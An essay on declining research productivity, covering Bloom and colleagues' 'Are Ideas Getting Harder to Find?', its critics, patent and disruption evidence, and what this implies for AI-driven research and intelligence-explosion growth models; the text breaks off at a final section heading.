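If 1,000 researchers once produced growth of 2% a year and the same growth now takes 2,000, research productivity has halved. Many growth theorists assume that research productivity stays constant. A fixed number of researchers could then keep an economy growing at a fixed rate forever, and permanently doubling their number would permanently double the growth rate. In 1995 Charles Jones, whose work Cowen later cited, pointed out that this did not fit the American record, because the number of researchers had multiplied but growth had not sped up.

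Other economists replied that a larger economy also makes more kinds of products. If the numbers of researchers and products both grow tenfold, each product still has the same number of people improving it, and research productivity for each product may be constant. National totals cannot show whether this happened, so Bloom, Jones and their two co-authors also studied single products, diseases and firms.

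### Counting researchers by what they cost

Research budgets pay for equipment as well as people, and some researchers are better than others. Bloom and colleagues therefore divide spending on research and development (R&D) by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. They call the result the effective number of researchers. Suppose a laboratory spends $10 million when that average income is $50,000, and later spends $40 million when it is $100,000. Its spending has quadrupled, but its effective number of researchers has only doubled, from 200 to 400.

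Dividing research spending by consumer prices instead of wages would bias the result. Wages rise faster than prices in a growing economy, so the same 200 researchers cost more each year even after adjusting for inflation. That increase would be counted as extra research effort, and research productivity would seem to fall when it had not.

Dividing by wages also adjusts for differences in talent, if pay reflects ability. If firms hire the best people first, later recruits earn less and so count for less in the measure. According to a critique on the blog Nintil, this adjustment is doubtful for universities, where a mediocre researcher may earn as much as a brilliant one, but more plausible for industry.

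### The whole American economy

For the economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues compare TFP growth in each decade with national investment in intellectual property, which is mostly R&D but also includes software, books, music and films. Between the 1930s and the 2000s, effective research rose by a factor of 23 and research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity therefore fell by about 5% a year, halving roughly every 13 years.

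Most of the 41-fold fall in research productivity comes from the 23-fold rise in research effort. Slower TFP growth contributed a factor of only about 1.8. Errors in the productivity statistics therefore matter much less here than in the debate about the slowdown after 2004. If true TFP growth since 2000 had been twice the official figure, research productivity would still have fallen by a factor of about 20. In slides on the published article, Bui (2025) summarises a similar reply to critics, which is that research effort doubles every 10 to 15 years, so the true growth rate would have had to double just as often for research productivity to stay constant.

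The timing of the decline gives less support to the stagnation thesis. Research productivity fell by a factor of 8 between the 1960s and the 2000s, which implies a factor of about 5 between the 1930s and the 1960s. Both are declines of roughly 5% a year. Ideas were getting harder to find just as quickly in the decades when American productivity grew fastest, so this alone cannot explain why growth slowed around 1970. *Draft for comment*, an essay on the same paper, likewise argues that stagnation does not follow from ideas getting harder to find, because an economy can keep growing steadily if it expands its research fast enough.

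### Eighteen times the researchers for the same doubling

Computer chips are the best-known case. Under Moore's law the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, which is 35% a year with continuous compounding. Bloom and colleagues treat that rate as constant from 1971 to 2014. Over the same period, effective research by chip makers and their equipment suppliers rose by a factor of 18. With effort in 1971 set to 1:

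- research productivity in 1971 was 35 ÷ 1 = 35
- research productivity in 2014 was 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9

Research productivity in chipmaking has fallen by 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If it had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have doubled the number of transistors on a chip every six weeks.

The chip industry's record fits poorly with Kurzweil's argument that growing success would attract more resources, which would then raise the growth rate itself. The industry did attract more resources, but its growth rate stayed the same.

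The factor of 18 depends on which research is counted. Bloom and colleagues collected figures for 30 semiconductor firms and 11 equipment makers, many of which also made other things. When they weighted each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research effort rose by a factor of 8. A broader count gave a factor of 26. Counting Intel alone gave a factor of 347, which means little because Intel did only 0.4% of the industry's research in 1971. Missing data on early firms would also exaggerate the rise, so the researchers included companies that few people now remember, such as Fairchild.

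Nintil suggests that Intel, by far the largest spender, may have become worse at research. Intel's R&D spending rose by a factor of 6.7 between 1996 and 2015, compared with 2.4 at its rival AMD. Yet AMD's processors became about six times faster on one test between 2016 and 2020, while Intel's became 1.5 times faster. The comparison makes AMD's research look more productive than it was, because AMD had been behind and could learn from Intel's work. AMD also relies on the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC to make its chips, and TSMC's research does not appear in AMD's budget.

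A recount in the same critique includes only TSMC and the equipment suppliers, leaving out Intel and all chip designers. Their spending rose more than fifteenfold between 1995 and 2015, while skilled wages nearly doubled, so effective research rose by a factor of 8.1. Nintil concludes that the original result stands, because this is close to the paper's narrow estimate of 8. But the recount implies that research effort grew faster, since it covers 20 years instead of 43. Adjusting spending for consumer prices instead of wages would make the rise about tenfold, using Nintil's figure of 55.5% for consumer price growth.

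### Crops and medicine

American yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5% a year on average. The table gives Bloom and colleagues' results for 1969–2009. The first pair of columns counts only research on better seeds, and the second pair adds research on crop protection, such as herbicides and pesticides.

| | Effort, seeds only | Research productivity (% a year) | Effort, with crop protection | Research productivity (% a year) |
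|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corn | × 23.0 | −9.9 | × 5.3 | −6.2 |
| Soybeans | × 23.4 | −7.3 | × 7.3 | −4.4 |
| Wheat | × 6.1 | −6.1 | × 2.0 | −3.3 |
| Cotton | × 10.6 | −3.4 | × 1.7 | +1.3 |

Under the wider definition of relevant research, the decline for cotton becomes a gain and the declines for the other three crops are smaller. The direction is clear for those three, but the rate depends heavily on which research is counted.

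American life expectancy has risen by a fairly steady 1.8 years per decade since 1950, not by a steady percentage, so Bloom and colleagues measure progress in medicine differently, by counting new drugs and years of life saved. Drug companies' research effort rose about ninefold between 1970 and 2014, while the number of new drugs approved each year less than doubled. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 5, or about 3.5% a year. It had fallen by a factor of 11 by 2007 but partly recovered by 2014.

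For individual diseases, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" estimates the years of life saved by lower death rates and divides them by the number of scientific papers on the disease. Research productivity fell by 0.6% a year for cancer as a whole (1975–2006), 6.8% for breast cancer and 3.7% for heart disease (1968–2011). If only papers on clinical trials count, the declines are 5.1%, 10.1% and 7.2%. This is the weakest of the measures, since the amount of work behind a paper varies and scientists may publish more papers simply to advance their careers.

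The cancer figures also show that ideas in a field can get easier to find before they get harder. Research productivity rose from 1975 until the mid-1980s. Between 1985 and 2006, the gain for each published trial fell from more than eight years of life per 100,000 people to just over one.

### Firms in America, Germany and China

To see whether these cases were typical, Bloom and colleagues studied publicly traded American companies. They used growth in a firm's sales, employment, market value or sales per worker as a sign of new ideas, and compared it with the firm's research effort. Across all their samples, research productivity fell by about 9% a year. It was roughly constant in fewer than 5% of firms, though it rose in 12% to 22% of them when measured by sales growth.

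Growth in sales is a rough measure of ideas. Young firms often grow fast and then slow down as they fill their market, even if their engineers are as inventive as ever. The researchers also excluded decades in which a firm shrank. For firms with three decades of data, counting those decades as growth of 1% a year changed the result only slightly, from −11.1% to −10.3%.

According to Bui, the published article adds census data on American manufacturers, which show a decline of 7.8% a year. With a head count of scientists instead of spending divided by wages, the decline is 6.0%, so the result does not depend on the choice of wage.

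*A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the same method to German and Chinese firms. The German data come from an official innovation survey covering 1992–2017 and include many small private companies. The figures below are annual percentage changes in research productivity for firms observed over two decades.

| Measure of growth | United States | Germany | China |
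|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | −13.6 | −7.8 | −27.3 |
| Employment | −10.3 | −7.0 | −15.4 |
| Sales per worker | −7.9 | −2.4 | −23.1 |

When sales of new products are also counted, research productivity in German firms fell by an average of 5.2% a year, a rate that halves it in 13 or 14 years. Boeing and Hünermund call this very close to the American rate, but that rate is for the whole American economy. On matching measures, research productivity fell more slowly in German firms than in American ones.

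The Chinese figures mostly reflect a country building up research from a low base. Effective research per firm grew by more than 20% a year, faster than sales. By the 2010s, the decline in Chinese research productivity had slowed to 7.3% a year.

### Difficulty per year and difficulty per doubling

The identity at the start measures research productivity but does not explain why it changes. A more general equation, which Jones and others developed in the 1990s, allows for two reasons:

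growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ (lambda) allows for duplicated effort. Doubling the number of researchers doubles the number of ideas they produce if λ is 1, but increases it by only 68% if λ is 0.75, perhaps because some of them make the same discovery.

The exponent β measures how much harder progress gets as the level of technology, A, rises. Each time A doubles, the growth rate that the same number of researchers can achieve falls by a factor of 2^β, so it halves if β is 1 and stays the same if β is zero.

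β already accounts for better tools. Mokyr argued that technology gives scientists taller ladders, and Nintil asks why difficulty should grow faster than the power of the tools. A positive β means that difficulty did grow faster, or at least that measured output changed as if it had.

With λ set to 1, research productivity falls each year by β times the growth rate of A, so β is the rate of decline divided by the growth rate. That gives 6.8 ÷ 35, or about 0.2, for chips and 5.1 ÷ 1.5, or 3.4, for the whole economy. The estimates of β in the table below are from Bloom and colleagues, and the last column is calculated from them. The crop figures count only seed research.

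| | Growth of A (% a year) | Fall in research productivity (% a year) | β | Researchers needed for the same growth rate after A doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 35 | 6.8 | 0.2 | × 1.1 |
| Listed firms' sales | 10 | 11.1 | 1.1 | × 2.1 |
| Cotton | 1.4 | 3.4 | 2.5 | × 6 |
| Whole economy | 1.5 | 5.1 | 3.4 | × 11 |
| Soybeans | 1.2 | 7.3 | 6.3 | × 79 |
| Wheat | 0.9 | 6.1 | 6.8 | × 111 |
| Corn | 1.4 | 9.9 | 7.2 | × 147 |

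Research productivity fell faster each year in chips than in the economy as a whole, yet chips have by far the smallest β, because chip makers go through doublings so quickly. Each doubling needed only about 14% more researchers than the one before, but there were 21 or 22 doublings between 1971 and 2014, which compounds to a factor of about 18. TFP takes 46 years to double at 1.5% a year, and that single doubling multiplies the number of researchers needed by about 11.

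Firms kept investing in chip research even as its productivity fell rapidly. Bloom and colleagues explain this by noting that computing is a general-purpose technology, so demand for better chips grew quickly enough to pay for the extra researchers. Research productivity fell steeply because the industry expanded its research so much, not because chips were unusually hard to improve.

Comparisons of β between fields need care, because doubling the yield of a cornfield is a much bigger achievement than doubling the number of transistors on a chip. Even within a field, β depends on the unit used to measure progress. If a chip's usefulness rose only with the square root of its transistor count, the growth rate would be 17.5% instead of 35%, and β would be 0.4.

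The estimates also depend on λ. Bloom and colleagues prefer a value of 1 because their wage adjustment already allows for less talented recruits, and because duplication should be less of a problem when research expands gradually. With λ at 0.75, research productivity falls by 4.1% a year for the economy and 5.1% for chips, and 19 of their 21 measures still show a decline. Duplication alone could explain the chip record only if λ were zero, which would mean that the additional researchers contributed nothing.

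But steady growth lets us estimate only the ratio of λ to β, not either value alone. If λ is 0.5 rather than 1, β for chips is 0.1 rather than 0.2. Arguments about self-improving AI depend mostly on this ratio.

The equation implies that with β at 3.4 and a fixed number of researchers, TFP growth would fall from 1.5% a year to 0.75% in about 20 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that slower growth in research effort may have contributed to the worldwide productivity slowdown of the early twenty-first century.

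### Whether exponential growth is a fair standard

Bradford DeLong objected to "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" as soon as the first draft appeared. In *Must-Read* (DeLong 2017), he called it "rather odd" to treat exponential growth as the normal case. The draft estimated that the number of chip researchers had grown by a factor of 25, rather than the 18 in the published version. DeLong replied that chips had become about 32 million times denser since the early 1970s. The latest doubling therefore added vastly more transistors than the early ones, and it did not seem surprising to him that it took 25 times as many people.

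The later figures support his point about absolute gains. By 2014 a chip held about 3 million times as many transistors as in 1971, and the industry employed 18 times as many effective researchers. Measured by the number of transistors each researcher added per chip each year, research productivity had therefore risen about 165,000-fold.

Bloom and colleagues largely concede the point about wording, writing that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But they chose the exponential standard because the theories they were testing assume it. It is also the relevant standard for the stagnation debate, which is about percentage growth in productivity. If research added the same number of dollars to output per hour every year, percentage growth would keep slowing.

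DeLong's objection works well for chips but much less well for medicine. Research productivity in medicine fell even though it was measured against a constant number of new drugs or years of life saved, not a constant percentage increase.

Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, goes further than DeLong. He thinks we should expect constant progress from exponentially growing research by default, and that it is "almost inconceivable that it could ever be otherwise". Nintil similarly thinks that science has probably always worked like this and that the growth models were wrong. This view fits the steady fall in American research productivity since the 1930s. The fall still matters, because research effort cannot grow faster than the economy forever.

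### Delayed results and worn-out knowledge

*Are Ideas Really Getting Harder to Find* (Alston and Pardey, 2022) objects to dividing a year's growth by the number of researchers in the same year, because research adds to a stock of knowledge that raises productivity over a long period and may eventually wear out.

By itself, the delay between research and its results makes little difference to the trend in research productivity. If results take 20 years to arrive and research effort grows at a steady 4.3% a year, the effort behind today's growth was less than half of today's effort, but it was growing at the same rate. Accounting for the delay therefore raises the estimated level of research productivity without changing its rate of decline. The delay matters more when research effort has recently started growing faster, as it did in China.

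A more serious problem is that if pests adapt to a resistant crop, some research only keeps yields from falling. Dividing yield growth by all research then understates what researchers achieve, and the error grows if more of their work goes into maintenance.

### Patents as a direct count of ideas

The most important recent challenge concerns the numerator, the number of ideas. Bloom and colleagues infer it from improvements in output, which also depend on whether anyone uses the ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* gives the example of plant breeders who develop better seeds that farmers are reluctant to try. Yields would stagnate and research would look unproductive, even though the seeds were better. Slow adoption therefore affects the estimates for crops, firms and the whole economy. It affects the estimates for chips much less, because the number of transistors on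 a chip directly measures what engineers can make.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) counts patents instead. It links American patents to census records of all private firms with employees and finds that patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose between 1977 and 2017. They fell among publicly listed companies, the group that Bloom and colleagues had used. "Breakthrough" patents, whose wording differs from earlier patents but resembles later ones, also rose per R&D dollar. Asterisk reports that firms now produce three times as many of these per R&D dollar as in 1977.

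Fort and colleagues also examined how a firm's patenting changes when it spends more on R&D. In the late 1970s, a 10% increase in R&D was associated with about 2.5% more patents, and by the 2010s with about 4.7% more. This suggests that additional research had become more effective, though patents still rose less than proportionally. But these estimates are closer to measuring λ, the return to adding researchers, than β, the rise in difficulty as knowledge accumulates. Better evidence on β comes from the number of patents firms obtained after allowing for their research effort, which showed a statistically significant long-run decline in only two of 18 tests.

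Fort and colleagues also object that if each field and period can have its own β, the equation will fit almost any history of growth and research. The estimates then summarise what happened in each field without showing that accumulated knowledge was the cause.

Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that many ideas are never patented and that those ideas may be the ones getting harder to find. Firms may also patent smaller inventions than they used to, and the patent office may have changed its standards. But Fort and colleagues find that the link between a firm's patents and its growth in sales per worker has not weakened. Ando, Bessen and Wang (2025) reach a similar conclusion without counting patents in *The Rising Returns to R&D*. They find that the effect of additional R&D on TFP rose in American manufacturing between 1976 and 2018. They suspect that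 new technology now becomes obsolete sooner, which would slow growth even without a shortage of ideas.

The patent evidence does not undermine the chip result, because maintaining the same rate of doubling did take 18 times as much research. For the economy as a whole, that evidence makes the word "ideas" in the paper's title hard to defend. Bloom and colleagues showed that each percentage point of growth now takes far more research, but the extra effort may be needed after an invention as well as before it.

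## Why research productivity falls, and whether AI researchers would face the same causes

The exponent β measures how much harder progress has become as technology has advanced, whatever the cause. Whether AI would face the same difficulty depends on that cause. If the remaining discoveries are simply harder, AI will find them harder too. But if progress has become harder for people in particular, perhaps because they now need longer training, AI would face less difficulty than β implies.

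### Using up the easy discoveries

Economists call Cowen's problem of low-hanging fruit "fishing out": the more fish people have taken from a pond, the longer the next one takes to catch. Existing knowledge also helps researchers find more, which Newton called standing on the shoulders of giants. Ekerdt and Wu (2024), in *Self-Selection and the Diminishing Returns of Research*, express the balance between the two effects as a single exponent, φ (phi):

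new ideas per year = A^φ × research effort

φ is positive when the help from existing knowledge outweighs the fishing out, and negative when the reverse is true. Dividing both sides by A turns the left side into a growth rate, so φ equals 1 − β. Bloom and colleagues' published estimates of β are 0.2 for chips and 3.1 for the whole economy (slightly below the 3.4 given by dividing 5.1 by 1.5), which imply a φ of 0.8 for chips and −2.1 for the whole economy. Each time the level of technology doubles, a fixed number of chip engineers adds about 1.7 times as much per year as before, while a fixed number of researchers across the economy adds a little under a quarter as much.

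Fishing out is one possible reason for a negative φ, but the estimate also includes the effect of anything else that made research less productive while technology improved. Nobody can count the easy discoveries that remain, so the main argument for fishing out is that researchers have a strong incentive to try the easiest ideas first.

AI researchers would have the same discoveries left to make as human researchers, but how easy a discovery is depends partly on who is looking for it. A machine can easily check a million cases, which would be tedious for a person, so AI might find easy discoveries where people had given up.

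### The burden of knowledge

Even if discoveries were no harder to make, researchers would have more to learn before they could start. Benjamin Jones (a different economist from Charles Jones, who worked with Bloom) argues in *The Burden of Knowledge and the "Death of the Renaissance Man"* (2009) that each generation of innovators inherits more knowledge than the last. Innovators can study for longer, which shortens their careers, or specialise more narrowly, which means they need teams to cover what they no longer know.

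Jones's 2005 working paper of the same title derived six predictions from this idea, and records of individual inventors were consistent with all six. Inventors were becoming older at their first invention, more specialised and more likely to work in teams, and doctorates were getting longer. Over the twentieth century, the average age at which Nobel prize winners and great inventors made their main contribution rose by about six years.

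Starting research later explains little of the fall in research productivity by itself. If a career runs from 24 to 60, starting six years later removes a sixth of it, whereas American research productivity fell 41-fold from the 1930s to the 2000s. Narrower expertise would have to account for much more of the fall, and its effect is harder to measure. Teams may also have grown for other reasons, such as expensive equipment and cheap communication.

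This burden would be much smaller for AI. Each person has to be trained separately, but a company can train a model once and run many copies of it. More knowledge may make training more expensive, but the cost is spread across all the copies. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (Castellacci, Ciarli and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI can also help human researchers, because it makes unfamiliar fields easier to search and might allow smaller teams to do work that once needed large ones.

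In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer reports that a trick from his speciality appears in an AI's solutions to two problems "so different, they could not be farther apart". The solutions were among hundreds of AI-generated results that OpenAI released in October 2026. The trick replaces a manifold, a kind of curved space, with an object from a distant branch of mathematics. Few people would have known both problems and the trick, and specialisation makes people miss this kind of connection. However, one case proves little about AI in general, and the trick itself came from human mathematicians.

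### A larger and less able workforce

Research productivity may also have fallen because the average researcher is less able than before. The share of the American labour force working in research has tripled since the 1960s. If research had already attracted many of the people best suited to it, the newcomers would lower average ability.

Ekerdt and Wu estimate that the average ability of researchers fell by 49% between 1960 and 2017, mainly because many more people went to college. They infer ability from pay. Researchers who left for other graduate jobs earned less than those who stayed, which suggests that people who are close to choosing another career are less able than the average researcher. Pay among researchers also became more unequal as the college population grew.

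If ability halved, each researcher would produce half as much. The eightfold fall in research productivity between the 1960s and the 2000s is three halvings, so this drop in ability could account for roughly one of them. Bloom and colleagues' wage adjustment would not have removed this effect, because it uses the average graduate's pay as its baseline and so misses a fall in the average graduate's ability.

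Unlike fishing out, this decline stops once research no longer takes a growing share of the workforce. Accounting for it makes predicted long-run growth 1.85 times as high in the models Ekerdt and Wu consider. In a standard model, the prediction rises from about 0.6% to about 1.1% a year.

The size of the estimate depends on a model of how people choose careers, but other data support its direction. Ekerdt and Wu's supplement of July 2026 compares inventors by the decade of their first patent. After allowing for the year of each patent, those who started in the 2010s received about 43% fewer citations than those who started in the 1980s. Between two generations of young Americans, scores on a military aptitude test fell among scientists and engineers but not among other workers. Ekerdt and Wu acknowledge that the citation result could partly reflect the burden of knowledge, because recent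 inventors may need longer to become productive.

A company that wants more AI researchers can copy its best model, so the last copy is as able as the first. But identical researchers tend to have the same ideas and make the same mistakes. Even models from different companies are alike in this way. Castellacci and colleagues cite a study of leading models from four providers, in which the correlation between any two models' errors in chemistry and physics was above 0.8. Duplicated work could therefore replace falling ability as the problem for AI research, and it would lower λ, the return to adding researchers.

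### Regulation and the growth that patents no longer explain

Henderson and Thiel suspected that drug regulation was holding back medicine. Requiring larger trials would increase research spending per new drug even if chemists were as good as ever at finding promising molecules. But regulation can't be the general cause, because research productivity has also fallen steeply in chipmaking, where engineers don't need approval to try a new design. An AI would face these rules wherever people do, so it could prove theorems without permission, but any drug it invented would have to go through the usual trials.

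Institutions can also slow growth after an invention is made. Fort and colleagues found that the link between a firm's patents and its growth had become stronger, although their title, which has growth rather than ideas getting harder to find, might suggest that each patent now brings a firm less growth. In 1977–82, when one firm's stock of patents grew 10 percentage points faster than another's, its sales per worker grew 1.2 points faster. By 2012–17 the difference was 3.7 points.

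The decline was in the growth that firms' own patents do not explain. The table breaks down sales growth among patenting firms, in percent over each five-year period. Rows may not add up because of rounding.

| | Total growth | Linked to patents | Linked to employment | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992–1997 | 11 | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| 1997–2002 | 15 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| 2002–2007 | 10 | 3 | −1 | 8 |
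| 2007–2012 | −6 | 2 | −5 | −3 |
| 2012–2017 | 6 | 2 | 5 | −1 |

Fort and colleagues suggest that firms may be learning less from each other's inventions. Companies with more than 10,000 workers hold about 70% of breakthrough patents and may be keeping rivals from using their ideas. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* adds slower workforce growth and lobbying by established firms as possible causes, but cites a finding that federal regulation alone cannot explain the decline in business dynamism. The 2007–12 period in the table includes the financial crisis, so weak demand probably explains part of that period's poor result. Some of the missing growth may have moved abroad, since the data cover only sales by American establishments.

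These results may differ from those of Bloom and colleagues partly because Fort and colleagues count new patents, while Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth. A firm that adds 100 patents to a stock of 1,000 has grown its stock by 10%, but if it later adds 200 to a stock of 10,000, the stock grows by only 2%. Research can therefore yield more patents per dollar even as percentage growth gets harder to achieve. This cannot be the whole explanation, because Fort and colleagues report that the growth rate of the total American patent stock also rose over the period.

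The Economic Innovation Group concludes that if the main obstacle to economic growth comes after invention, AI researchers could produce far more ideas without raising growth in proportion. But AI might also help firms learn about and adopt each other's inventions.

### The dispute over disruptive science

Patent counts are a poor measure of how original the ideas are. In 2023 Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk reported in Nature that papers had become much less disruptive since 1945, and patents since 1980. They measured disruption with citations. A paper counts as disruptive, having displaced the earlier work it builds on, if later papers cite it but not that work, and as consolidating if they cite both. If seven later papers cite only the paper, three cite both, and ten cite only the earlier work, the paper scores (7 − 3) ÷ 20 = 0.2 on a scale from −1 to 1.

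Holst and colleagues later argued that errors in the data had produced the result. If a database has no references for a paper, it can't show later papers citing the same sources, so the paper gets the maximum score of 1. Suppose, for illustration, that the true average score is always 0.01, but references are missing for 10% of old papers and 1% of new ones. The measured average would then fall by about 80%, from 0.109 to 0.020.

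Park and colleagues replied that the decline remained statistically significant when they used the critics' own dataset, measure and statistical model, according to *Is Innovation Becoming Less Disruptive?*, an inventory of 105 studies by Wu, Wu and colleagues (2026). The inventory reports that the large majority of these studies found a decline. One exception is by Petersen and colleagues, who found almost no trend in 7.8 million papers from 1995 to 2015 after applying statistical controls. Wu, Wu and colleagues object that this period came after the steepest part of the decline.

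The three researchers who wrote the disputed study also helped write the inventory, so it is not neutral. Many of the 105 studies use the same databases and similar measures, so they are far from independent. The studies that avoid citations are more convincing. One, which analyzed the wording of American patents, found that their disruptive potential had fallen to about a quarter of its peak by 2010. Missing references therefore probably exaggerated the decline in the original study but did not create all of it.

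A lower average disruption score doesn't necessarily mean fewer important discoveries. One of the listed studies found that the share of papers with a positive score fell from nearly 50% in 1965 to under 20% in 2020, while the number of highly disruptive papers stayed about the same. This is consistent with falling research productivity, since there were far more scientists by the end of that period. But the finding doesn't show why productivity fell, so it can't settle whether AI researchers would do better.

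### AI's record in mathematics

Mathematics now offers a more direct test. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, djbinder (2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 had been resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than had been resolved between 1992 and 2025, when the record for a single year was four. The most famous of these problems was the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, which Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved with the company's AI in November 2026.

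OpenAI's October release gives an idea of the cost. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the company gave a model about 4,000 open problems and got results on 372. The model fully solved 63% of these and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of computing, which Leech et al. estimate very roughly at $100 to $1,000. Even if every failed attempt also cost $1,000, the total would be $4 million, or about $11,000 per result. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model did more than search for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

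This is strong evidence that many mathematical discoveries were still within reach of a researcher with broader knowledge and more patience. It is weaker evidence that AI avoids fishing out. The model made no progress on about nine in ten problems, and the ones it solved were presumably the easiest for it. If so, the same model will solve fewer of those that remain, and the pace will last only if models keep improving or receive much more computing power. Six months is too short a time to tell whether the acceleration will last.

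The results also have little economic value so far. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson wrote that he knew of no direct practical use for any of the 372, but expected some to follow once people understood the ideas behind them.

### From proofs to experiments

In the natural sciences, where researchers have used AI mainly as a tool, the record is more mixed. Castellacci and colleagues describe a study of 41.3 million papers by Hao and colleagues, which found that scientists who used AI published 3.02 times as many papers as others and received 4.84 times as many citations. But AI adoption reduced the range of topics scientists studied by 4.63%, and engagement between scientists fell by 22%, as work moved towards areas with plenty of data. The comparison overstates the benefit to individuals if productive scientists adopt AI sooner. The narrowing of topics is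 small, but one would expect the range to widen if AI were already freeing science from specialisation.

OpenAI's results, by contrast, covered most broad areas of mathematics. The difference may be partly because OpenAI posed thousands of existing questions from across the subject, whereas scientists choose their own and have good reason to prefer those that AI can help with. Mathematicians can also state a problem without collecting any data, but a biologist studying a rare disease may have only a few patients' records and can't produce the missing data by reasoning.

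Mathematics also makes it unusually easy to tell success from failure. A computer can check each step of a proof written in a formal language such as Lean, and 42% of OpenAI's results came with a complete proof of this kind. A company can therefore run thousands of attempts and discard those that fail. By contrast, finding out whether a proposed drug works takes years.

Suppose a new drug needs two years of analysis and eight years of laboratory work and trials. An AI that did all the analysis instantly would shorten the process from ten years to eight. For this reason, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect AI to speed up mathematics, computer science and computational biology much more than particle physics or drug development. Better predictions could reduce the number of experiments, but somebody would still have to run the decisive ones.

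The AI achievements listed in the Google DeepMind paper *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) fit this pattern. Besides proofs, they include faster algorithms, improved chip circuits and software repairs, nearly all of which a computer can test. AI has also proposed new uses for existing drugs, but doctors still have to try those on patients. Genewein and colleagues say that nobody knows when such frictions would slow AI that does AI research. That work needs no patients or particle accelerators, but testing an idea often requires training a model, and the computing power for such experiments is limited.

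## Returns to research and the intelligence explosion

Even if research productivity falls, so that each improvement in AI takes more research than the last, an intelligence explosion could still happen if the research workforce grows faster than the research gets harder. Chip makers faced the same problem for four decades and kept up their pace by hiring more engineers. In AI, the workforce could grow without any hiring, because better software lets the same computers run more AI researchers, or more capable ones.

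### Yudkowsky and Chollet on self-improvement

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had debated the subject with Hanson in 2008, wrote about returns in a 2013 essay, "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics". *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) summarises his definition of an intelligence explosion as a process in which effort put into improving intelligence speeds up the returns on further effort. Yudkowsky compared this to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each fission sets off slightly fewer than one more on average and grows if it sets off slightly more than one. He also argued from human evolution that returns need not fall steeply, since a brain three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's gave people abilities that no chimpanzee has. That is evidence about what larger brains can do, but it doesn't show how hard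 it is for a mind to design a better one.

The AI researcher François Chollet disagreed in a 2017 essay. He argued that science is already a self-improving system. Scientists build computers and instruments that help later scientists, and the number of scientists has grown exponentially, yet in his view progress has only been steady. He attributed this to each field getting harder, training taking longer, and larger numbers of people being harder to coordinate.

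Science lacks one part of Yudkowsky's loop, though, because a better microscope helps a biologist but doesn't create another biologist. The number of scientists grew because governments and firms paid for more of them.

Suppose each advance in AI takes twice as much research as the one before, the kind of difficulty Chollet had in mind. If each advance also triples the AI workforce, the next one takes two-thirds as long. If it enlarges the workforce by only half, the next one takes a third longer. The history of science is good evidence that research gets harder, but it provides no evidence about how many extra researchers an advance in AI would add.

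AI researchers remain divided about explosive growth. Field and colleagues interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 and found academics more sceptical than people at the leading companies. The sample is small and probably not typical, since most of the 182 people invited did not take part.

### When growth speeds up

The growth equation that Bloom and colleagues used can describe this loop:

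growth rate of A = α × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the quality of AI software and S is the effective number of researchers. As before, λ allows for duplicated effort and β for rising difficulty. Now suppose that AI does all the research on a fixed stock of computers, and that A measures how efficiently the software runs. Doubling A lets the same computers run twice as many AI researchers, so S = k × A, where k is a constant. Substituting this into the equation gives

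growth rate of A = c × A^(λ − β)

where c combines the constants. If λ is larger than β, every improvement raises the growth rate. If λ is smaller, every improvement lowers it, and if the two are equal, growth is steady. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, express the condition as a ratio, the returns to research:

r = λ / β

Growth speeds up when r is above 1. When λ is 1, r is also the number of times the software's level doubles each time cumulative research effort doubles.

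The table shows three cases with λ = 1, assuming the first doubling of A takes a year. The figures are in months.

| | β = 0.5 (r = 2) | β = 1 (r = 1) | β = 1.5 (r = 0.67) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First doubling | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8.5 | 12 | 17 |
| Third | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Fourth | 4.2 | 12 | 34 |
| Fifth | 3 | 12 | 48 |
| All five | 34 | 60 | 135 |

In the first column each doubling takes about 0.71 times as long as the one before, and in the last it takes about 1.41 times as long. If the pattern in the first column continued without limit, infinitely many doublings would fit into 41 months, as in von Foerster's population curve. In the last column progress never stops but keeps slowing.

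Ideas get harder to find in all three columns, but that alone does not rule out an explosion. With β at 0.5, a fixed number of researchers would improve the software only 0.71 times as fast after it doubled. But the number of researchers doubles too, so growth becomes 2 × 0.71 ≈ 1.41 times as fast.

Bloom and colleagues' estimates imply values of r that vary widely by field. With λ at 1, r equals 1/β, which is about 5 for chips, 0.9 for the sales of listed firms, 0.3 for the whole economy and 0.14 for corn yields. The low figure for the economy is therefore weak evidence about AI software. The high figure for chips is also weak evidence, because twice as many transistors need not mean twice as many researchers, and a new chip design adds no computing power until somebody has built the factory. The debate concentrates on software because improvements to it can be used in further research immediately.

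### Estimates of r for AI software

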